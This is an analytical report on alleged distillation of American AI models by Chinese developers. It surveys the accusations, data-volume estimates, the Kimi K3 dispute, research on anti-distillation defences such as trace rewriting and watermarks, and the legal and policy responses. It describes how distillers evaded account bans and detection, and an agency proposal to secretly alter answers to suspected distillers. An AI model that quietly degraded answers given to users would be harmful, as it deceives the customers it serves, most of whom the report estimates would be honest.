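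These rows can't show a trend because each uses a different test. The last row concerns Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Two weeks before Epoch AI published that result, Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking, as Ruberry reported. The result and the warning can both be true if Anthropic meant the first version of Mythos, which UK AISI dates to April 2026 and describes as one of the largest jumps it had measured. An open model would then have reached that level about half a year later.

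### The accusations

American companies and agencies say that Chinese companies closed much of the gap through unauthorised distillation, meaning distillation that breaks the teacher's terms of service.

| Date | Accuser | Accused | What the accuser alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Took reasoning traces from OpenAI's models |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges with Claude |
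| February 2026 | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges |
| July 2026 | White House | Moonshot | Used Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 |
| 8 September 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Billions of tokens since late 2024 |
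| 30 September 2026 | OpenAI | Moonshot | Wide-scale distillation |

Anthropic gave the most detail. It doesn't sell Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes companies getting access through resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched data attached to Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. Moonshot and MiniMax mostly wanted to copy Claude's skill at programming and using tools. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

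In a joint advisory, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation wrote that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

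China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to the state newspaper Global Times (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). In July, Beijing had accused American companies of training on Chinese models (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026). Thinking Machines' use of Kimi K2.5 is a public example, although Moonshot publishes that model's weights without restrictions, so using it required no unauthorized access.

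Neither side's account is easy to check. Only the American companies can see the traffic, and Anthropic published its totals and the kinds of evidence it used but not the records. Only the Chinese companies know what went into their training data. A count of exchanges shows that somebody collected answers, but not how many of them a company trained on or how much its model improved. Examining the finished model doesn't settle the question either, because a Chinese model that sounds like Claude or ChatGPT may have picked up the habit from American models' answers on the web. DeepSeek found such answers in its own pretraining data.

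CyberScoop's summary of the government's advisory lists xAI's Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for "its R1 and R3 models". Grok 4 came out in July 2025, about six months after R1, so DeepSeek can't have used it to train the original R1. CyberScoop may have confused the names of later DeepSeek models.

The best evidence outsiders can read is in published papers. The Reuters investigation in The Straits Times covered more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers describe using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They then scored this material and used it to train smaller Qwen models. In another, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of programming agents. These projects show that training on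 another model's outputs is ordinary and fairly open. But they are much smaller than the campaigns Anthropic describes and involve small or specialised models, so they can't show how much distillation matters to the best Chinese models.

### How much text 16 million exchanges could hold

Lambert turned Anthropic's counts into an estimate of the training data they could have produced. Moonshot and MiniMax together had 16.4 million exchanges with Claude. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens in each, which gives

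$$16.4\text{ million} \times 10{,}000 = 164\text{ billion} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 16.4\text{ million} \times 25{,}000 = 410\text{ billion},$$

or roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is 8 to 20 times the 20 billion in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set, enough in Lambert's view to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. It is still small next to pretraining, at less than 3% of the tokens that went into R1's base model.

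The same assumption implies 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens for DeepSeek, under 1% of what Anthropic counted for the three companies. Lambert expected this to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, and thought a small team had probably been experimenting without most of the company knowing. Anthropic still listed DeepSeek first, which Lambert attributes to DeepSeek's fame in the United States. Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges became public after he wrote, and by Anthropic's count they outnumber those of the other three companies combined.

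The weak point of this estimate is the number of tokens per exchange. Ten thousand is plausible for a long reasoning trace. But when a model works as an agent, much of each exchange is text that the customer sends, such as files and the record of earlier steps, and a student model learns little from seeing it again. At 1,000 useful tokens per exchange, the total would be 16 billion, less than Olmo 3's set. The September advisory describes billions of tokens over millions of exchanges for six companies, which would also suggest a lower figure, although "billions" is imprecise. Epoch AI estimated MiniMax's share at perhaps 100 billion tokens.

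The number of outputs a company collects is also only a rough guide to how useful they are. Lambert points out that fitting Claude's answers into a company's own training process is itself a research problem. He doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training and sees it mostly as a way to get more compute. A company that can't buy enough chips can still buy tokens generated on someone else's.

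### One factor or the main one

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All sides have an interest in the answer. American officials are considering sanctions. Anthropic wants tighter chip export controls and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. The developers want credit for their own work.

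The length of the gap doesn't show how a rival caught up. A company would finish a few months behind whether it trained on a new closed model's answers or read about a new method and rebuilt it. R1 followed o1-preview by about four months, and people have explained it both ways.

In experiments where student models trained on a teacher's text, skills transferred more easily than knowledge, and the student's base model limited how much it could gain. All the accused companies except perhaps the smallest pretrain large models of their own, and buying Claude's answers would not do that for them. On that evidence, distillation could explain a good part of why a model catches up quickly on a skill such as using tools, but little of how its developer got a strong base model. Calling distillation the main reason rivals catch up would be too strong for the whole gap, but might be right for particular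 skills at particular times.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, and press coverage such as Gordon's put it in "Fable-level territory". On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 with the outputs of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The September advisory alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, for Kimi K2 and K3.

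Moonshot's best-known reply to the charge of IP theft came from an employee, Randy Xian, who joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in fifteen days. Fable had gone public on 1 July, and K3 launched on 15 July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes outside experts who found no justification for the charge and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

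The joke is right about pretraining, which takes weeks or months, but less convincing about the last stages of post-training. Fine-tuning a model on another's answers can take days or less, and MiniMax allegedly redirected its collection to a new Claude model within a day. The window may also have been longer than fifteen days, since yaroslavvb's data from 17 June already include a score for Fable 5. The argument also doesn't apply to older Claude models, from which Anthropic says Moonshot had collected 3.4 million exchanges by February. At most, Xian's dates establish that Fable can't have shaped K3's base model and had little time to shape the rest.

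Nor do K3's nine in-house teachers clear Moonshot, because the company could have trained them partly on bought answers.

A week after the launch, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of K3's hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, and with the best American models.

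| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench, 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 0 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

K3 finished the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models manage six or seven. The security company Irregular reported similar results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 but had no verified solutions on Irregular's hardest set.

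The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that distillation might explain the weak results. This is plausible because American companies block much of the hacking help their public models could give, and the two institutes had to have those safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. A company that collected answers from the public versions would have seen few examples of working attacks, so it could have copied Claude's programming skills without its hacking skills.

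But a company that never touched Claude might get the same pattern. Learning to break into software takes a lot of reinforcement learning in specially built environments, and a developer with less compute, or less interest in the subject, would fall behind there first. K3's ordinary benchmark scores are also weak evidence for the accusation, since the private tests show that such scores often overstate an open model's ability, however its developer trained it. The hacking assessment is also narrow. The institutes call it preliminary and based K3's overall score on a single benchmark, because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests they could run.

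Moonshot's training data and dated records of its requests to Fable would settle the matter. Comparing two versions of K3, one trained with the American outputs and one without, would be even better, but only Moonshot could make them.

### Papers, people and proof that it can be done

A company can also learn from a leader without using the leader's model. An Epoch AI essay calls this copying innovations. Researchers publish papers, talk to each other and change jobs. The essay also describes a "four minute mile" effect, named after the running record that others soon matched once somebody had broken it. When one company shows that a method works, the others know it is worth pursuing, even if they have few details.

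With limited public information, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1 in 2024, several companies produced reasoning models within months, some using several times less training compute. DeepSeek then published how it had built its reasoning model, R1, so later companies could follow its method.

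Leaders can use these routes too, which limits how much a follower gains from them. Leading companies also read DeepSeek's papers, and they can hire its researchers. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice what DeepSeek pays, even after adjusting for prices. Copying also takes time, since a company that knew a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which shows that followers don't learn everything they need from rivals.

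### A tenfold shortage of compute

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. It considers three ways a poorer company could make up the difference: inventing better methods faster, copying the leaders' methods, or training on their outputs (distillation). Only inventing better methods could put the poorer company ahead, but that requires experiments, which need compute, and the richer companies have more compute and probably more of the best people. Copying helps both sides. Distillation helps the poorer side more, though probably by a factor of several, and less than ten. Epoch AI concludes that these companies probably can't fully make up the shortage, but says the evidence is limited.

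Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, seemed to suggest the opposite in December. He wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, less than outsiders tended to assume. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also gives figures for pretraining loss, which measures how well a base model predicts text (lower is better). According to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on the article, GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss of about 0.904, and o3 has 0.902. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the three score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 therefore came after pretraining.

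Kaplan's claim is good news in one respect for companies short of chips. If a leading model needs less compute than outsiders thought, a strong Chinese model trained with modest compute is less suspicious. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, against a speculative $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ for GPT-5, an elevenfold difference. K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored less than two points below it. Kaplan said only "most", though, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than $10^{26}$.

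Kaplan and Epoch AI are also talking about different budgets. Kaplan's figure is for training one model, while the tenfold gap is in everything a company spends on compute, including the experiments that produce better algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

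$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

A company with the same labour as a rival but a tenth of the compute progresses $10^{0.45} \approx 2.8$ times more slowly. The exponents are a guess, but they show how better algorithms can account for most recent gains while a company's ability to find those algorithms still depends on compute.

A follower has one more advantage, which is that every level of ability gets cheaper to reach after somebody has reached it. Suppose the compute needed for a given level falls by a factor $g$ each year. A company that can spend $r$ times less than the leader on a training run then reaches the leader's level after

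$$t = \frac{\log r}{\log g} \text{ years}.$$

Despite its title, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecasts a $g$ of about 20 over the next year, with a range from 2 to 200. For a tenfold shortage, a $g$ of 20 gives a lag of about nine months, close to what the private benchmarks show. A $g$ of 200 gives five months, and a $g$ of 2 gives more than three years. The four-month lag on Epoch AI's general index would need a $g$ of 1,000, so either the followers' shortage in a single training run is smaller than tenfold or the benchmarks overstate their abilities. Because $g$ includes whatever the followers gain from distillation, the formula can't separate that gain from other progress.

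Epoch AI expects the shortage of computing power to grow over the next two or three years, as American companies build data centres and export controls hold Chinese companies back. At a $g$ of 20, going from a tenfold to a thirtyfold shortage would lengthen the lag from nine months to almost fourteen. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

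## Can a developer stop others from training on its outputs?

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private but sells its answers to anyone who pays. If rivals can learn much of what they need from those answers, keeping the weights private protects the developer's lead only to the extent that it can protect the answers too. Most of the available defences make the answers worse or harder to get for everyone, including honest customers. Researchers have tested several of these defences, nearly always on small models.

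### Hiding the reasoning trace

The simplest defence is to return the answer without the working. Much of an output's value for training another model is in the working, as *The Distillation Game* showed with school word problems.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compares hiding the working with other ways of altering a teacher's output. The teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general conversation. Jiang altered the answers in nine ways, trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each version, and tested the resulting models. Jiang also scored the altered answers to see what a paying customer would lose. The table gives the strongest version of each defence.

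| Defence | Student, maths | Student, code | Student, conversation (out of 10) | Teacher's maths, as customers see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Another model rewords every answer | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72% |
| 30% of answers replaced by plausible wrong ones | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

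Rewording the answers gave no protection, because the reworded answers still contained the same solutions. Giving wrong answers hurt customers far more than it hurt the student model. Only removing the worked steps from the answers made a large difference, and only in mathematics, where the student ended up worse than before its training, apparently because it had learned to skip the steps.

The 12.6% in the last row needs explaining, because deleting the working after a model has finished shouldn't change its answer. If the deletion often lost or garbled the answer too, bad training examples caused part of the student's fall, and the defence looks both more effective and more harmful to answer accuracy than it is. When a commercial developer hides the trace, its customers can't check the reasoning, but they still get the answer with no loss of accuracy.

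The test covers one teacher and one student from the same family, so the exact scores may not carry over. The result for code probably does because, as Jiang suggests, a program contains its own logic, so a student can learn from it without commentary. The same should hold for agents, because their commands and file edits have to reach the customer's computer to be useful. According to Anthropic, programming and tool use are also the abilities Moonshot and MiniMax mostly wanted from Claude.

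### Spotting the customer who is building a rival

A developer can also try to block customers who want to train on its outputs. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), Anthropic uses classifiers to look for distillation patterns in its traffic and has tightened identity checks on the account types fraudsters use most. The NSA, CISA and FBI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), advise developers to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage and for subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole enterprise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about suspects, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying* (2026).

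When Anthropic banned accounts, other accounts replaced them within hours. Just Security calls such defences triage because losing an account barely affects the company using it.

Detection also flags honest customers. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Suppose they were among 10 million accounts in total, and a classifier flagged 90% of them along with 1% of the honest accounts. It would flag 21,600 distillers and about 99,800 honest customers, so more than four in five flagged accounts would be innocent. The total and the error rates are invented, but the same problem arises in detecting any rare offence. The honest customers who look most like distillers are the heavy users, who pay the most.

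The agencies also recommend that developers "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. In the example, most people who received altered responses would be honest customers, and nobody would have told them about the changes. The recommendation is tolerable only if the altered answers are still right.

### Rewriting traces so that they teach less

Several groups have tried to alter the outputs of a "teacher" model so that its answers stay correct but other models learn less from them, which has proved difficult. Antidistillation sampling (2025) changes which words the teacher chooses as it writes, and DOGe (2025) retrains the teacher's last layer. *Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) edits the reasoning trace after the teacher has finished writing it. A small model reduces the trace to a list of steps and the links between them. Software then merges neighbouring steps,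 and the teacher rewrites the result as dense, formal prose with few intermediate details. The final answer is copied unchanged.

The teacher in these tests was the 7B model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The scores are for GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

| Model | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Answer-then-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher | 90.7% | 71.7% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
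| Student: Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.2% | 38.9% | 72.8% | 11.2% |
| Student: Llama-3.2-3B | 66.3% | 28.4% | 61.9% | 19.0% |
| Student: Gemma-3-1B | 46.2% | 19.3% | 43.8% | 14.7% |
| Student: Llama-3.2-1B | 35.1% | 12.0% | 32.3% | 5.0% |

Antidistillation sampling hurts both the students and the teacher, while DOGe does little harm to either. Answer-then-Edit does far more damage to the students and leaves the teacher's accuracy unchanged, but it roughly doubles the processing for each answer. A model that rated how natural the edited traces read scored them at most 6% lower.

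That judge didn't measure whether the edited working was still useful to a reader. Li and colleagues wrote the edits to be hard to learn from, drawing on cognitive load theory, an account of why people learn badly from cluttered and badly organised teaching material. A customer who reads the working to understand or check a solution should have the same trouble as the student model.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, used the same teacher and had a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, rewrite the teacher's traces. To find the most damaging rewriting instruction, they had one model propose instructions, trained small stand-in students on traces rewritten under each, and showed the model the scores before it tried again. The best instruction cut student accuracy by up to 61%, to below 20% on both GSM8K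 and MATH. The effect persisted when they paraphrased the traces before training.

The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the rewriting model corrected its mistakes. A company protecting the world's best model has no better model to do the rewriting, so it can't count on the same gain.

Rewording did not protect the outputs in Jiang's study, but it greatly reduced what the students learned in the other two. The instructions probably explain the difference. Jiang's rewording model had to keep the meaning, while the other two were told to make the text worse for teaching or to remove the details students learn from. Jiang's students could also solve many of the problems before training, while the others were much smaller models, most of them not trained as assistants.

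That leaves open how a strong student would fare. Ma and colleagues saw larger losses in more capable students, but the most capable one in that experiment had 3 billion weights, and the companies that American developers worry about train models hundreds of times larger. All the tests also used questions with short answers, which left plenty of surrounding text to spoil. When a customer asks for a working program, nearly all of the text is the answer, so there is little else to spoil.

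### Marking outputs to recognise a student later

Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026), in *Asking Back*, doubt that any developer can in practice stop others from collecting its model's answers. They think the useful question is whether a developer can leave a trace that an auditor could later find in a model trained on those answers.

The best-known kind of watermark subtly changes the teacher's word choice. A secret key and the last two tokens determine a "green list" containing half the vocabulary, and the list changes at every position. The teacher slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but the key's owner can detect the watermark by counting them. In 2024 Sander and colleagues showed that a student trained on this text learns a weaker form of the same preference, and they called such text "radioactive".

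Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, set out the test. A model that has never seen marked text should choose green tokens half the time. If a suspect chooses them with frequency $g$ over $n$ different contexts, the probability of a result at least that extreme by chance is no more than

$$p = e^{-2n(g - 0.5)^2}.$$

At 52% green, $p$ is 1.8% over 5,000 contexts and 0.03% over 10,000. At 51%, reaching the same confidence takes four times as many contexts, so detecting a faint watermark requires a great many questions.

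Making the mark stronger makes the teacher worse, because the teacher more often picks a word that isn't its best. Xu and colleagues try to spend that damage where a student will absorb it. They run a small stand-in student beside the teacher and adjust the score of each token $t$ in proportion to

$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(\mathbb{1}[t \in S] - L),$$

where $q_t$ is the stand-in's probability for the token, $S$ is the green list, $\mathbb{1}[t \in S]$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other, and $L$ is the total probability the stand-in gives to green tokens. Take the student from the three-token vocabulary, which gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let A and C be green. Then $L$ is 0.7 and the adjustments are +0.15 for A, −0.21 for B and +0.06 for C. The older method would raise A and C equally. This one puts most of the effort into A, which the student was likely to say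 anyway.

The researchers trained 100 students on marked answers to GSM8K questions and 100 on unmarked ones, again with DeepSeek's 7B distillation as the teacher. In the most realistic setting, the student came from a different model family than the stand-in, and the auditor saw only the student's text.

| | Older green-list mark | Antidistillation fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's score with the mark | 66% | 67% |
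| Marked students caught, with no false alarms | 24 of 100 | 55 of 100 |

The new method catches more than twice as many students but still misses nearly half. It raised no false alarms among 100 unmarked students, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is high for an accusation of this kind. The mark also lowers the teacher's score substantially. The same teacher scored around 90% without a mark in the other two studies, though with somewhat different settings. Few companies would accept such a loss for all their customers, so Xu and colleagues suggest marking only suspicious traffic. But marked text may then be a small part of the student's training data, and in their tests the mark weakened as that part shrank.

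Ma and colleagues used a different kind of mark, a secret association between two phrases that they inserted into 10% of the traces. They later asked the student about the first phrase to see whether it would produce the second. Using 20 questions to an 8B student, they detected the mark in all 100 trials, with 2 false alarms in 100 trials on an unmarked student. The mark didn't reduce the teacher's accuracy. In the same test, an older method that swaps synonyms gave a false alarm every time.

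Yang and colleagues used a habit as the mark. They gave the teacher a hidden instruction to end its answers with a follow-up question, then trained 63 student models from three model families under several versions of the scheme. With the strongest version, the students asked such questions at 45% to 89% of the teacher's rate, depending on the family. Twenty people who compared the answers hardly noticed a difference in quality. However, the students had no earlier training as assistants, and many commercial chatbots already ask follow-up questions, so the habit would be weaker evidence that a real suspect had trained on the teacher's outputs.

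A mark also can't show how the student model's developer obtained the text. If a customer posts marked answers on the web and another company's crawler collects them, that company's model may carry a faint mark even though the company never broke any terms. Using separate marks for suspicious accounts would make it easier to tell, since answers given to those accounts are less likely to end up on public pages.

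### Recognising a teacher without a mark

Most public accusations rely on cruder signs, most commonly a model claiming to be another company's model. In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 told users that it was ChatGPT, and many people took this as proof of distillation.

A year earlier, xAI's Grok had refused a request, citing OpenAI's rules. An xAI engineer explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's answers and that Grok had picked some up in pretraining. Nobody can rule out the same explanation for V3 calling itself ChatGPT, and DeepSeek did find OpenAI's answers in its pretraining data. In 2022, a model that called itself ChatGPT would have been strong evidence that its developer had deliberately trained on ChatGPT's outputs. That evidence gets weaker as the web fills with model output, because more models will pick up the habit without their developers intending it.

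Shared phrasing and shared mistakes have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues think such accidental resemblances can support other evidence about which model was the teacher but can't replace a deliberate mark.

### Contracts, copyright and trade secrets

Distillation is not illegal in itself, according to a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times. Developers therefore rely first on their terms of service. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training a competing system without permission. Google's API terms have a similar clause. Bloomberg reported, however, that the companies tolerate distillation for smaller, less advanced systems.

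A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. A customer who trains a rival model on Claude's answers has broken its contract with Anthropic, but someone who finds those answers on a website never agreed to one. If the customer is a reseller or used a false name, the developer has to prove who was behind the account and then collect damages from a company in another country.

Copyright would reach further because it binds everyone, but American law grants it only to works with a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 2025 in a case about a picture made by a computer program. Under OpenAI's terms, any rights in an answer belong to the customer. Developers are also in a weak position to argue for broad copyright protection, since they trained their own models on other people's writing.

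Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner keeps secret. A model's weights fit that description well, and a hidden reasoning trace might too, but a company sells the answers its models give to millions of people. Just Security describes whether a large collection of answers can be a trade secret as a novel question, and prefers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American law against unauthorised access to computers. That law concerns how someone gained access, and the use of false credentials is the clearest wrongdoing in the affair. But American prosecutors would have great difficulty bringing anyone in China to trial.

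### The memorandum, the bill and the threat of sanctions

Because of those difficulties, the companies have turned to the government. On 23 April 2026 the White House science office sent federal agencies a memorandum on the subject, NSTM-4 (summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, 2026). The government promised to share information with developers, help them coordinate, work out good practice and "explore a range of measures" against offenders. Uren's *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026) calls these steps reasonable but similar to those that failed to stop two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the American policy institute IAPS, also calls for specific ways to hold offenders accountable and for a link to chip policy.

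In June a presidential memorandum directed defence and intelligence officials to work with "willing" companies on protecting their models, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* (2026).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The bill would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of the companies responsible, and it would authorise sanctions against them. It will lapse if it hasn't become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027, with Democrats in control of both houses. The push in Congress during November was for stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

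Sanctions remain a threat. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that they would be "on the table", along with the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology. In talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, Reuters reported. In September, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

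The legal bar for adding a company to the Entity List is low. Officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company is acting against American interests. The published facts are not entirely clear, though. The September advisory's list of models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Grok 4, which both came out after the original versions of R1 and V3.

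The Commerce Department added Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, to the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. According to the September advisory, Z.ai had still distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Its GLM models were also among the strongest open-weight models that year. The listing makes it harder for Z.ai to buy American chips, but it doesn't stop anyone from opening an account under another name. Just Security therefore proposes a ban on American cloud companies supplying these developers, followed by full blocking sanctions, which would freeze them out of the dollar economy. It acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

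Nathan Lambert of Interconnects expects restrictions on distillation to be far harder to enforce than chip controls. Chips are physical goods made by a handful of companies, yet a senior American official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. A few billion tokens of text fit on a memory stick, and the text is legal for most of its buyers. Uren, who also considers chip restrictions the more effective tool, expects Chinese developers to make every effort to get around any measures Washington takes against distillation.

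### Holding the best model back

A developer can avoid most of these problems by not selling access to its best model, or by selling it late and only to customers it has checked. Rivals can't train on a model's outputs if nobody outside the company has received any. The developer can still use the model itself, including to train the cheaper models it does sell.

Anthropic limited access to the first Claude Mythos, which dates from April 2026, mainly because of the model's skill at hacking. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic was preparing a wider release of models in that class, and Fable 5 went on sale on 1 July. For nearly three months, a rival with an ordinary account could not collect Mythos's answers.

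How much a developer loses by delaying a model's release depends on how much rivals rely on its outputs. Suppose the model would have no equal for eight months. If rivals need its outputs to match it, the eight months begin at release, so a three-month delay postpones the income but doesn't shorten the lead. If rivals would catch up through their own research anyway, the eight months begin when the developer finishes the model, and the same delay leaves only five months to sell it without an equal. Distillation seems to speed up rivals' progress on some skills, such as using tools, more than their work on a strong base model, so the actual loss probably lies between these two cases.

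American developers recover the billions they spend on computing through subscriptions and API sales, and that income pays for the next model. If only one company holds back a model for three months, its customers can try OpenAI or Google in the meantime. Checking customers' identities costs less than waiting, but it turns away small firms and individuals who can't or won't prove who they are, including some who would have been good customers.

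## Are released weights enough to build a comparable system?

A company that can't get the outputs of a rival's model, or won't break a contract to get them, can download a strong open-weight model instead. It then has all of that model's capabilities, on the same day as everyone else. Building a model that is as good or better requires several things that the download doesn't include.

### What a download lets a developer do

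The simplest use of released weights is to run the model as it is. The American delivery company DoorDash gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, according to Gordon. According to Moonshot's own model card, the newer Kimi K3 scores 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and Claude Fable 5 scores 88.0%. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, K3 scores 43.5% and Fable 5 scores 53.3%.

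How well the model works in practice also depends on its harness, the software that passes it files, runs its commands and decides how much of its earlier work it sees. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the programming-tool company Cursor, lists two scores for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real software bugs. Moonshot reported 73.0%, and Cursor got 65.1% in its own harness. The gap was much smaller for K3, which scored 67.5% on another programming test in Moonshot's harness and 67.3% in a different one.

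A developer with the weights can also change the model. It can fine-tune the model on private documents without sending them to anyone, or shrink it by storing each weight in fewer bits. Inkling, the open-weight model that Thinking Machines released in July 2026, needs 2 terabytes of chip memory in its original form and 600 gigabytes in a 4-bit version, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026). A 1-bit version is 86% smaller than the original but keeps about 74% of the original's accuracy by one measure.

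The developer can generate as much training data as its chips can produce, with complete reasoning traces, and doesn't need an account that could be banned. It can also have the model score a student model's text token by token, as on-policy distillation requires. This is harder when the two models split text into different tokens, but Hugging Face recommends a method called GOLD that matches probabilities across vocabularies. The developer could then use Inkling to train almost any downloadable model.

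### The cost of running Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot trained it to work with 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, so the weights should take up about 1.4 terabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), presumably because some parts need more bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 usually makes a model several times smaller, as it did for Inkling, but the K3 download already includes that reduction.

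For the model to run at a useful speed, its weights have to fit in the chips' own memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so K3 needs 20 of them for the weights alone. The earlier calculation for Llama 3.1 405B implies a price of about $27,000 per chip, so 20 would cost roughly $545,000. Eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips can also hold the model, according to Vast.ai, which rents out chips.

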